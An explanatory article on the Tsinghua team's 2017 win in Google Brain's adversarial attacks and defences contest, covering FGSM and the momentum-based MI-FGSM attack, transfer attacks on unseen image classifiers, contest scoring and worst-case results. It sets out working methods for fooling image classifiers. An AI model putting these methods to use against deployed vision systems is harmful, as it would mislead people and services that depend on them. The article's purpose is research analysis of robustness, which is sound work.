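# How winning the 2017 adversarial competition shaped Tsinghua's robustness research

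## The contest, the team and the basic ideas

In October 2017 a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks of the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defences. The contest pitted programs that alter images to fool a classifier against programs that try to classify the altered images correctly. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised it for NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The winners entered as TSAIL, the name of a machine learning group in Tsinghua's computer science department.

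Over the following years, members of the team published attacks on models they could not inspect, built benchmarks for robustness (how well a model's accuracy holds up under attack) and tried their methods on commercial products. Zhu Jun, one of the two senior members, also co-founded RealAI, a company that sells AI security. Tsinghua University dates Zhu's role at the company from 2018. The victory came before this work, which suggests that it set the direction but does not prove it.

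### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues. A classifier correctly labels the original a panda, but with a faint layer of noise added, it labels the photograph a gibbon with very high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, an account of the contest by Akiba, a member of a rival team, reprints the illustration.

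The noise resembles static, but it comes out of a calculation. A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction in which to move it. The same calculation works on the pixels of an image. An attacker who has the model can work out which way to nudge every pixel so as to raise the loss, and then nudge them all at once. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

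x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, J the loss and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. Changing a single value by ε would hardly ever matter, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for classifiers at the time, has 268,203 values, and nearly all of them move in the harmful direction together.

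In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers and several of the leading teams write that the one-step method takes little computation but often fails, especially against a defender who expects it. Attackers therefore often take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

The ε in the formula is also the *perturbation budget*, the most that any pixel may change. In the contest it was 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 1.6% to 6.3% of the full range. The budget is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". Kurakin and colleagues point out that a model that resists every change within the budget may still fail when someone alters the background heavily, even if people can still easily recognize the picture.

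An attack can also be *non-targeted*, where any wrong label counts as success, or *targeted*, where only one chosen wrong label does. The contest used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a non-targeted attack on the panda image could succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model itself. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and gradients, is a *white-box attack*. A *black-box attack* works without the parameters or gradients, which people outside the company that runs the model normally can't access.

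Some outsiders can send the model inputs and see its outputs. A *query-based attack* uses those outputs, for instance to search step by step for an image that the model misclassifies. Without queries, an attacker has to rely on *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a *surrogate model*, which they can inspect, and submits the resulting image to the hidden target. If queries are possible, the attacker can also use the target's outputs to train a surrogate that imitates it closely.

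Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Attackers can raise that share by attacking several surrogate models together, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to exploit a weakness that the target also has.

The most popular defence in research papers was probably *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. It had known faults by 2017. The model tends to resist the particular attack used in training, but other attacks still get through. It may also learn gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker while the boundaries between the model's categories stay roughly where they were. A white-box attack then fails because it has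 no useful gradient to follow, but an adversarial example made on a surrogate, whose gradients still work, can succeed. This is one reason defenders as well as attackers are interested in transfer, which can expose robustness that is only apparent. A partial remedy was to train on adversarial examples drawn from several models, and the organisers used a classifier trained this way as their reference point in the defence track.

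The 2017 contest involved only digital attacks, in which the attacker controls the exact pixel values that reach the model. Some of the Tsinghua researchers' later work also covered physical attacks. In these, the attacker can only place objects in front of a camera, and changes in angle, distance and light weaken the effect.

### How the contest worked

Researchers at the time had trouble telling whether a new defence was any good. Its inventors usually chose the attacks to test it against, so a high score might only mean that they had left out the right attack. Similarly, a new attack might succeed only because the attacker had set up the defence badly. Kurakin and colleagues wanted independent teams, each trying to win, to provide the attacks and defences for these tests. They regarded the results as less conclusive than a mathematical proof but more realistic than a test carried out by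 a defence's inventor alone.

The conference was running a competition track for the first time. NIPS (2017) received 23 proposals and accepted five, and the adversarial contest was the only one of the five announced as having no monetary prizes. The best entrants could expect a talk or a poster. If winning changed anything at Tsinghua, it did so through reputation and know-how.

The contest had three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence. Teams submitted programs through the contest website Kaggle, and the organisers ran them on 100 of Google's cloud machines. An attack program received images in batches of 100, together with a budget for each batch, drawn at random from the four values. In the targeted track, it also received a wrong label to aim for with each image. The organisers trimmed any change that went over the budget and then ran every defence on the output of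 every attack. Attacks earned points for fooling defences, and defences earned points for labelling images correctly, so a team's score depended heavily on who else had entered. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Each program had 500 seconds for a batch, or five seconds per image. Images it had not finished by then received no points. The limit constrained attackers because each additional step or surrogate model takes computing time.

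The attack programs could not query the defences they would meet, so both attack tracks were black-box contests without queries, and a strong entry had to transfer. However, the organisers had deliberately picked a familiar task so that participants could reuse existing ImageNet classifiers, which gave attackers plenty of good surrogates and a fair idea of what the defenders would build on. The defences that came second and fourth both put a processing step in front of adversarially trained classifiers of a kind that attackers also had. An outsider who attacks a commercial face recognition service seldom knows as much about the target, so success in the contest is weaker evidence about commercial systems than the word "black-box" might suggest.

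The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 as a development set and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring, so that nobody could tune a program to the test images.

| Date (2017) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Announcement |
| Early July | Launch |
| August 1, September 1, September 15 | Optional development rounds, scored on the 1,000 development images |
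| October 1 | Deadline for final submissions, scored on the 5,000 secret images |
| December 8 | Presentations at the conference |

In each development round, the organisers ran all current entries against each other and scored them the same way as in the final, so a team could see how its program fared against real opponents and then revise it. Only the last round determined the winners.

### The team

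Kurakin and colleagues list the same six people for all three winning entries: Dong Yinpeng, Liao Fangzhou, Liang Ming, Pang Tianyu, Zhu Jun and Hu Xiaolin (surnames first). *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017), the programme entry for the December session, lists only Dong, Liao and Pang as speakers for both the winning attack and the winning defence. Dong's page at Tsinghua University credits the victory to the same three.

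Zhu and Hu were the faculty members. Zhu earned a doctorate at Tsinghua in 2009, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and works mainly on statistical machine learning. An undated Tsinghua staff list shows Zhu as co-director of TSAIL (Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning) and Zhang Bo as its director. Hu came to Tsinghua in 2007 as a postdoctoral researcher under Zhang, joined the faculty in 2009, and works on deep learning and computational neuroscience.

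Zhu's and Hu's research is better described as two lines of work within one group than as the work of two separate groups, since Hu had worked inside TSAIL since 2009, according to Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu* (2021). Dong is the first author of the attack paper. Liao and Liang are equal first authors of the defence paper, and Hu's profile marks Hu's name on it with an asterisk, which usually indicates a corresponding author. Liao and Liang also led a medical imaging paper with Hu, on judging whether lung nodules are malignant. The attack therefore probably owed more to Zhu's students and the defence more to Hu's collaborators, although Dong, Liao, Pang, Zhu and Hu are named on both papers.

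Dong and Pang were beginners. Dong finished a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in June 2017 and began a doctorate under Zhu in September, after two of the development rounds had opened and a month before the final deadline. Dong's earlier conference papers covered crowd scenes and ways to compress neural networks and make them easier to interpret. Pang also graduated from Tsinghua in 2017 and went on to a doctorate under Zhu. Liang had started earlier, and the Tsinghua SAIL Group announced in December 2015 that Liang had received a Baidu Scholarship, an award for students.

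The two were new doctoral students, so the triple victory could plausibly have decided what they worked on next. It may also have mattered less, since they had to choose a subject anyway and had already spent part of the summer on this one.

### Did the victory direct the later work?

Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), seems to follow almost directly from the contest four years earlier. Its technical chapters begin with the momentum method that won the attack tracks, then cover a second transfer attack, a query-based attack on face recognition that Dong also tried on a commercial system, a variant of adversarial training, and a benchmark for image classifiers. Zhu supervised the thesis, and Hu sat on the examining committee.

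The question is whether the victory directed this work on black-box transfer, benchmarks and commercial testing, or whether the group would have done much the same without it. The effect of winning also has to be separated from the effect of taking part, because every serious entrant gained working code, a summer's experience of transfer attacks and a sense of what rival teams could do, while only one team took first place in every track. Evidence from timing, testimony and comparison with others would be needed to show that the victory directed the work.

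For the win to have shaped the later projects, they must have started or changed course after the contest. Work already under way by the summer of 2017 cannot have begun because of a result from October. But a later date proves little by itself, because interest in adversarial examples was growing well beyond Beijing.

Testimony means what the members wrote or said about their reasons. A CV that lists the first places shows only that the members were proud of them. A statement that the contest exposed a problem the group then set out to solve would be much stronger evidence, especially if it was made at the time and not in a later company profile. Winners also have a reason to say that their win mattered.

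Comparative evidence of the win's influence is the hardest kind to get, since nobody can rerun 2017 with a different winner. The nearest substitutes are the teams that placed just behind TSAIL and the groups that worked on robustness without entering. If they turned to the same problems at about the same time, the win explains much less. Members of the winning team can also be compared. Hu shared the win, and Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin HU* lists adversarial attack and defence as one of his two major interests. Yet the papers in Hu's profile tend to concern physical attacks, such as printed textures that fool person detectors and clothing that hides its wearer from infrared cameras, while Dong and Zhu built benchmarks and studied transfer.

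## What the contest scores show

TSAIL's three first places were decided by average scores. An attack's score was its success rate over all the defences it met, and a defence's score was its accuracy over all the attacks. TSAIL won the defence and targeted tracks clearly and the non-targeted track by half a percentage point. After the contest the organisers also calculated worst-case scores, and TSAIL would not have won any track outright on those.

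### How the scores work

Each success on a single image, whether for an attack or a defence, was worth one point. Kurakin and colleagues then divided each entry's points by the most it could have earned, so every score lies between 0 and 1:

Non-targeted attack: S(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k 1{d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k}

Targeted attack: S(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k 1{d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k}

Defence: S(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σ_a Σ_k 1{d(a(I_k)) = y_k}

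Here I_k is one of the N images, y_k is its true label and t_k is the wrong label that a targeted attack had to produce. Attack a changes the image into a(I_k), and defence d then gives it the label d(a(I_k)). 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. |D| and |A| are the numbers of defences and attacks that counted for scoring.

TSAIL's defence earned 691,044 points, a score of 0.953164. Its non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points (0.781644) and its targeted attack 211,161 (0.402211). Dividing points by score gives a maximum of 725,000 for the defence and 525,000 for each attack, which suggests that the defence was scored against 145 attacks and each attack against 105 defences, on 5,000 images each. Teams had submitted 156 attacks and 107 defences, so 11 attacks and two defences seem to be missing. If an entry crashed or ran out of time on some images, the organisers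 did not use it to score the other side, because an attacker could otherwise have gained points from a defence that broke down. This probably explains the missing entries.

Neither the attack nor the defence scores when a targeted attack produces a wrong label other than the chosen one. This may have happened often. Kurakin and colleagues report tests by FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track, where attacks built on a single model made other models less accurate but almost never produced the chosen label.

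### The size of TSAIL's lead

| Track | TSAIL | Second place | Lead (percentage points) | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 95.3% | 92.4% (iyswim) | 3.0 | 77.3% |
| Non-targeted attack | 78.2% | 77.7% (Sangxia) | 0.5 | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 40.2% | 36.9% (Sangxia) | 3.3 | 20.0% |

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) write in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that their defence won "by a large margin". That is fair by the contest's own measure. TSAIL's defence mislabelled 33,956 images and the runner-up's 55,445, so TSAIL made 39% fewer errors. Its lead over second place was more than twice the gap between second and fifth. The targeted track was similar. TSAIL finished 3.3 points ahead, and the next three teams were within half a point of each other.

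TSAIL narrowly won the non-targeted track, by 2,514 successes out of 525,000 attempts, or about 24 images per defence. Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile in Lund, who entered alone, was runner-up in both attack tracks. Huang is therefore a natural comparison for judging what the victory changed, but a rough one, because someone working alone at a company has different reasons to continue this research than a university group with new doctoral students.

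The organisers supplied simple entries as baselines. TSAIL's attacks scored at least twice as high as the baselines, and its defence made about a fifth as many errors as the best baseline defence. But many teams beat the baselines, which ranked 56th in defence, 44th in non-targeted attack and 24th in targeted attack.

Every attacker could practise on the baseline defence while TSAIL's own defence stayed hidden, which probably explains some of TSAIL's 18-point lead over it. The baseline was an adversarially trained classifier that had won the first development round in August, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They published it after that round, which let attackers run white-box attacks on it, and most of the top final-round defences built on it. TSAIL used it both as a surrogate for its attacks and as one of the classifiers in its defence.

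### Average and worst case

To get a defence's worst-case score, the organisers calculated its accuracy against each attack separately and took the lowest figure:

W(d) = min_a (1/N) · Σ_k 1{d(a(I_k)) = y_k}

For TSAIL's defence, the result was 11.8%. Against its hardest attack it labelled only 592 of the 5,000 images correctly.

| Defence | Rank in the contest | Average score | Worst-case score |
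|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A failure on that scale barely lowers an average over 145 attacks. Without its hardest attack, TSAIL's defence would have scored 95.9% instead of 95.3%. Even a defence that mislabelled every image from one attack would score 99.3% if it labelled all the other images correctly.

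Such failures were rare, though. TSAIL's defence made so few errors in total that at most 12 of the 145 attacks could have pushed its accuracy below half. It is a good choice against an ordinary attacker from this field. But if the attacker can try many methods and keep the best, 11.8% is the more relevant number, and Moraes's entry looks better.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, that entry simply made random changes to each image before passing it to the published classifier. Alone, that classifier fell to 1.9% against its hardest attack. The random changes took hardly any time, since both entries needed a median of 17 seconds per batch. Attackers had probably fitted their images so closely to the published classifier that even a small change made many of them fail. If they had known about the random step, they could have designed images to survive it, so the 53.6% score doesn't guarantee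 robustness either.

If entries had been ranked by their worst case, Moraes would have won the defence track and TSAIL would have come fifth at best. The organisers published worst-case scores for only a few entries, so TSAIL's exact place is unknown. In the non-targeted attack track, where the worst case is the success rate against the most resistant defence, Huang would have won with 34.1% and TSAIL would have come fourth at best with 13.6%. In the targeted track, every attack scored zero against at least one defence, so they would all have tied.

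TSAIL's narrow non-targeted win depended heavily on which defences had entered. On the defence that resisted TSAIL's attack best, Huang's attack did better by at least 20 percentage points, or 1,024 images. Three more defences like that one would have put Huang first.

One participant also re-ranked the attacks using a method similar to PageRank, Google's way of ranking web pages, to give more weight to success against strong defences. Akiba's team, which had come fourth in the contest, came first in this ranking. Most teams repeatedly calculated gradients for each image, but Akiba's had trained a neural network to turn an image directly into an adversarial example. Akiba thinks defenders struggled with the attack because it was so different from the others.

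These re-rankings are not quite fair to TSAIL. Entrants knew that the average would decide the contest and designed their programs for it. Under a worst-case rule, TSAIL might have submitted something else and still won. But the re-rankings do show that its victory is evidence of strong average performance, and much weaker evidence that its defense was the hardest to beat or its attacks the hardest to resist.

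Even the worst-case score can overstate a defence's robustness. Suppose two attacks each fool a defence on half of the images, but on different halves. The defence's worst-case score is 50%, yet an attacker who can use both attacks fools it on every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack, though it notes that the two scores are often very close in practice.

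### What the rules rewarded

In the non-targeted track, the rules rewarded attacks that transferred to other models, though mostly to models derived from familiar ones. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, the fifth-placed entrant, toshi-k, describes attacking three public classifiers, including the published baseline, and smoothing the gradients so that the images would transfer better. In Huang's tests on classifiers left out of the attack, the attack at the largest budget fooled an ordinary classifier on about 92% of images, but two adversarially trained ones on only 58% and 63%.

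The targeted track depended less on transfer. TSAIL's members write in the organisers' report that they saw no transfer in their targeted attacks, so they aimed at several commonly used public models. Their score of 40.2% probably reflects how many defenders had built on those models. The targeted win is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on unknown systems than the non-targeted win, even though its margin was larger.

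An average also favours entries that do well against typical opponents, and many of the opponents were alike. Akiba had the impression that most teams had built their attacks from the same gradient-based steps. Carlini and colleagues warn that nearly identical attacks add little to a test, so 145 attacks amount to far fewer than 145 independent tests. A defence could score well by handling the popular method, even if it failed against an unusual one.

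The scores also combine results from four perturbation budgets. Every attack had the same budget for a given batch, which was fair to the entrants. But a single score can't show whether a defence's accuracy falls gradually as the budget grows or collapses at some point. A robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, would show that.

Programs had 500 seconds per batch and earned no extra credit for finishing early, so attackers had every reason to use nearly all of that time. TSAIL's non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds and its targeted attack 392, and some rivals came within ten seconds of the limit. toshi-k chose 15 steps for the non-targeted attack so that it would finish in time, and writes that more steps or more models would easily have made it stronger. Akiba's method took only 76 seconds. TSAIL's defence was also fast, with a median of 51 seconds against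 87 to 129 for the next four, a difference that would matter in a real product.

### What the contest left out

Attackers could not query the defences, so they needed images that would fool as many unknown systems as possible. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, whose own 2018 contest allowed queries, call defending against such general-purpose attacks "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for one model.

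Attackers also couldn't make a true adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works. They did adapt somewhat to common types of defence. The fourth-placed defender, erko, used a filter that smooths the image, and reports that during the competition attackers developed smoothed adversarial examples that fooled such defences up to 50–60% of the time. But nobody could study TSAIL's finished defence for weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues, who include the contest organisers Goodfellow and Kurakin, consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". By that standard, TSAIL's 95.3% is weak evidence of how its defence would fare against a well-informed attacker.

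The scoring also left out unaltered images, so a defence could lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs without a direct penalty. Every attack was digital, so the scores do not measure how well defences handle physical objects placed in front of a camera.

In the contest, TSAIL's defence faced attacks by dozens of other teams that wanted to win and whose programs TSAIL had not chosen. The results are much better evidence than its inventors' own tests, even if many of the attacks were similar.

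A high contest score still falls well short of proving that a defence is robust. The organisers write that a defence can do well against a whole set of attacks and then fail against a new one that works in a way the defence's designers did not expect. They read the gap between average and worst-case scores as a sign that models with high average accuracy could still be fooled by an adversary able to find the right examples. Even so, they conclude that practical applications may be able to reach a reasonable level of robustness in the black-box case.

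The evidence for TSAIL's attacks is firmer than the evidence for its defence. TSAIL earned each of its 410,363 non-targeted points when a defence gave a wrong label, and later discoveries cannot change those results, although some of the images might have been mislabelled without any attack. The defence's score shows only that the attacks submitted by October 2017 mostly failed against it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) describes a single better attack that reduced the method's accuracy to 0% with full access to the model.

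## Experiments on the winning attack

TSAIL won both attack tracks with the *momentum iterative fast gradient sign method* (MI-FGSM), which changes a familiar iterative attack so that each step follows a running total of all the gradients so far instead of only the latest one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this roughly doubled how often the adversarial images fooled models the attacker had not seen. Other researchers have reproduced the gain, but the explanation for it is less certain, and many newer attacks fool unseen models far more often.

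The attack combined existing techniques. Momentum dates from a 1964 paper on optimisation, and Liu and three colleagues had already attacked several models at once. Dong and Pang were also working on adversarial examples before the win. The paper cites a June 2017 preprint on robust training by Pang, Zhu and a colleague, and an August preprint by Dong, Zhu and two colleagues that used adversarial examples to make networks easier to interpret. Both came out before the final deadline.

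### One step or many

FGSM, the one-step method, rests on an approximation. For a small change δ to the image, the loss is roughly

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ_i δ_i · g_i

where g_i is the gradient for pixel value i. If no δ_i may be larger than ε in either direction, the sum is largest when every δ_i equals ε · sign(g_i). FGSM would therefore be the best possible attack if the approximation were exact.

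The loss function is curved, so the gradient at the original image can be inaccurate once every pixel has changed by 16 intensity levels. Dong and colleagues write that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate model. In their tests, FGSM fooled Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, on only 72.3% of images, even though it used that model's exact gradient.

The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes T smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

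x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, y)), with x_0 = x and α = ε/T

Each of the T steps changes every pixel value by ε/T, so the total change cannot exceed ε. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each step changes every pixel value by 1.6. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every image, but the same images fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 16–23% of the time, compared with 25–28% for FGSM.

Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the image fits one surrogate so closely that it fools few other models. Attacks transfer at all because different classifiers draw similar boundaries between categories, but the boundaries are not identical. Near a given photograph, the surrogate may have small regions of wrong labels that other models lack. I-FGSM always takes the step that looks best at that moment, so it easily ends up in one of these regions. Dong and colleagues compare creating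 an attack to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as performance on new data.

### Adding momentum

MI-FGSM keeps a running total g, which starts at zero:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}), with α = ε/T

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same overall size before the method adds it to the total. The team added this because the size of the gradient varied from step to step, and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The *decay factor* μ sets how much of the old total the method keeps at each step. If μ is 0, the method is just I-FGSM, and if μ is 1, all past gradients count equally.

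Take an "image" with only two pixel values, and suppose that the surrogate's gradients at three successive steps are (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, −0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). The absolute values in each pair already add up to 1, so the division changes nothing. With μ = 1:

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running total | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | up, up | (0.7, 0.3) | up, up |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | up, down | (1.5, 0.1) | up, up |
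| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | up, up | (2.2, 0.4) | up, up |

At step two, the gradient for the second value turns slightly negative. I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes a full step back. With momentum, the earlier 0.3 outweighs the −0.2 and the value keeps rising. If the budget is 12, each step is 4, and I-FGSM ends with changes of (12, 4) while MI-FGSM ends with (12, 12).

The example is simplified, since the two methods have reached different images after step two and would normally have different gradients at step three. Momentum does not prevent every reversal. If the second gradient had been (0.6, −0.4), the total would have been (1.3, −0.1) and MI-FGSM would have turned back too. If the second gradient had been (80, −20), adding it undivided would have almost erased the first step's influence, but the division reduces it to (0.8, −0.2).

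### Attacking several models at once

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, known as a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. TSAIL averaged the logits of K surrogates and attacked the result as if it were a single model:

l(x) = Σ_k w_k · l_k(x)

The weights w_k add up to 1. An attacker could instead average the models' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues had done, or their losses. Dong and colleagues preferred logits because they preserve more detail about each model's output. For example, probabilities of 99% and 99.99% are almost equal, but with two classes the gap between the logits is twice as large in the second case.

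The choice of what to average also affects how much each surrogate contributes to the gradient. Suppose the attack has already fooled one model, which gives the true label a probability of 1%, while another still gives it 99.9%. If the attacker averages the losses, the fooled model's true-class logit has about 990 times as much influence on the gradient as the other model's, so almost the whole step targets the model that is already fooled. Averaging probabilities reduces the imbalance to about 10 to 1, and averaging logits removes it. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) also analyses the gradients. From best to worst, it ranks attacking the surrogates one after another, averaging logits, averaging probabilities and averaging losses.

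### Results on unseen models

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that all their models labelled correctly, so every wrong label was due to the attack. They tested four ordinary classifiers and three trained on adversarial examples from several models (*ensemble adversarial training*). They ran the attack with ten steps, μ = 1 and a budget of 16, the largest in the contest. The table shows how often images made on Inception v3 fooled each model.

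| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet v2-152 | Three adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8–11.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1–7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8–15.2% |

The other three ordinary classifiers gave similar results as surrogates. In ten of the 12 pairs of an ordinary surrogate and an ordinary target, MI-FGSM more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate, and it raised the rate by over 80% in the other two. I-FGSM usually transferred worse than FGSM, but it did slightly better in two of the 12 pairs, both with Inception v3 as the target.

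Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) replicated the result in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, using different photographs and a 101-layer ResNet. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the three other ordinary models on 44.5%, 42.0% and 36.3% of images, compared with 20.3%, 18.5% and 16.1% for I-FGSM.

Dong and colleagues next attacked three ordinary classifiers together and tested the images on the fourth.

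| Unseen model | Best single surrogate, momentum | Three surrogates, logits, no momentum | Three surrogates, logits, momentum | Three surrogates, probabilities, momentum | Three surrogates, losses, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
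| ResNet v2-152 | 50.6% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Momentum and extra surrogates each helped by about 16 to 26 percentage points. Averaging logits mattered much less, but it beat averaging probabilities by 3 to 5 points and averaging losses by 4 to 9 on every unseen model, with or without momentum. With only a third of the gradient calculations, momentum with one well-chosen surrogate did about as well as plain iteration with three, although a real attacker would not know in advance which surrogate to choose.

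The adversarially trained models were harder to fool. Using a single surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the most resistant of them on fewer than 16% of images at best. The team then attacked six of the seven models together for 20 steps and tested the images on the remaining one. MI-FGSM fooled the three adversarially trained models on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, about twice I-FGSM's rates. Dong and colleagues thought these were the most robust ImageNet models then available, and claimed to be the first to show that they were vulnerable to black-box attacks.

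The surrogates included two other models trained in the same way as the target, but the attack does not seem to have needed them. Wang, Lin and colleagues used only four ordinary surrogates and ten steps, and still reached 39.7%, 35.5% and 23.8%.

The team also tested values of μ from 0 to 2, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer rose to a peak at around 1 and then fell, which fits the underfitting and overfitting account. With μ above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones, so later steps increasingly repeat the first and the attack becomes more like FGSM.

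As the number of steps increased from 1 to 10, I-FGSM transferred less and less, while MI-FGSM continued to transfer well. MI-FGSM's success rate on the ResNet also grew fastest as the perturbation budget increased from 1 to 40, so the attack needed a smaller and less visible change to reach a given rate.

### The contest entries

For the non-targeted track, TSAIL attacked eight public classifiers at once. Four had ordinary training, three had ensemble adversarial training, and the last was an older adversarially trained Inception v3, which TSAIL weighted a quarter as much as each of the others. The ResNet version is uncertain, because Kurakin and colleagues list the 101-layer one and Dong and colleagues list the 152-layer one. The attack used μ = 1 and ran for ten steps. With eight classifiers, this required 80 gradient calculations per image, which took most of the time allowed.

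This entry scored 78.2% in the contest, far above the 23–40% that the same method achieved on unseen adversarially trained models, even though the contest mostly allowed smaller perturbations. The gap is probably because the defenders relied on familiar classifiers. The paper's experiments are therefore a better guide to how the attack performs on an unfamiliar model.

The targeted entry used a different update, which Kurakin and colleagues describe:

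g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y*) / std(∇ₓJ(x_t, y*))

x_{t+1} = x_t − α · clip(round(g_{t+1}), −2, 2)

Here y* is the chosen wrong label, and the minus sign is there because the attack must lower the loss for that label. The program divided the gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the running total to whole numbers and cut it off at −2 and 2. A pixel value with a weak total therefore did not change, and one with a strong total moved two steps at once. With the sign function, every value moves by one step unless its total is zero. Dong and colleagues give a targeted version with the L1 division and the sign function, and state that their method won both tracks, which is only loosely true for the targeted track.

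At the smallest budget, 4, the targeted program attacked Inception v3 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 for 40 steps, with twice as much weight on the Inception-ResNet. At the larger budgets it ran for 20 steps and added three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, with a weight of 1/11 each, while the original two had 4/11 each. The team probably weighted the Inception-ResNet heavily because the organisers had published it as a baseline and opposing defences were likely to use it.

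The team reported that its targeted attacks in the contest did not transfer. In the paper's tests, targeted attacks transferred slightly, but only with a perturbation budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum. At that budget, MI-FGSM produced the chosen label on over 99% of images for the surrogate models, 11–18% for unseen ordinary models, and less than 1% for adversarially trained ones.

*CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an entry for a follow-up contest, reports that TSAIL's attack gave no targeted transfer even with 1,000 steps, so a shortage of computing time does not explain the failure. Randomly changing the image before each gradient calculation produced targeted transfer but needed at least 100 steps, while smoothing the gradient produced it with only ten. Momentum was evidently not enough to keep a targeted attack from fitting its surrogate models too closely.

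### Does momentum work for the reason given?

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum steadies the direction of the attack, and that a steadier attack escapes local maxima of the loss that only the surrogate model has. They found that successive steps were more similar in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. But this follows largely from the method, since with μ = 1 each running total of gradients differs from the previous one by a single gradient. The measurement confirms that the direction is steadier, but it doesn't show that the steadiness makes the attack transfer to other models.

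They mention another possible reason. Steps that keep the same direction do not cancel out, so the total change to the image is larger, and a larger change may fool more models regardless of its direction. In the two-value example, the total change has a length of 12.6 for I-FGSM and 17.0 for MI-FGSM, although both are subject to the same limit on each value.

The size of the change alone can't account for MI-FGSM's success, though it may account for some of the lead over I-FGSM. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so its total change is about as large as the budget allows. Yet its images transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 only 28.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM's.

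The team also ran tests that limited the length of the total change instead of the change to each pixel. With Inception v3 as the unseen model, momentum raised the success rate from 65.3% to 89.7%. This doesn't settle the matter either, because steps in conflicting directions still partly cancel out, leaving the attack without momentum well inside the limit. A cleaner test would compare the two methods using changes of equal length.

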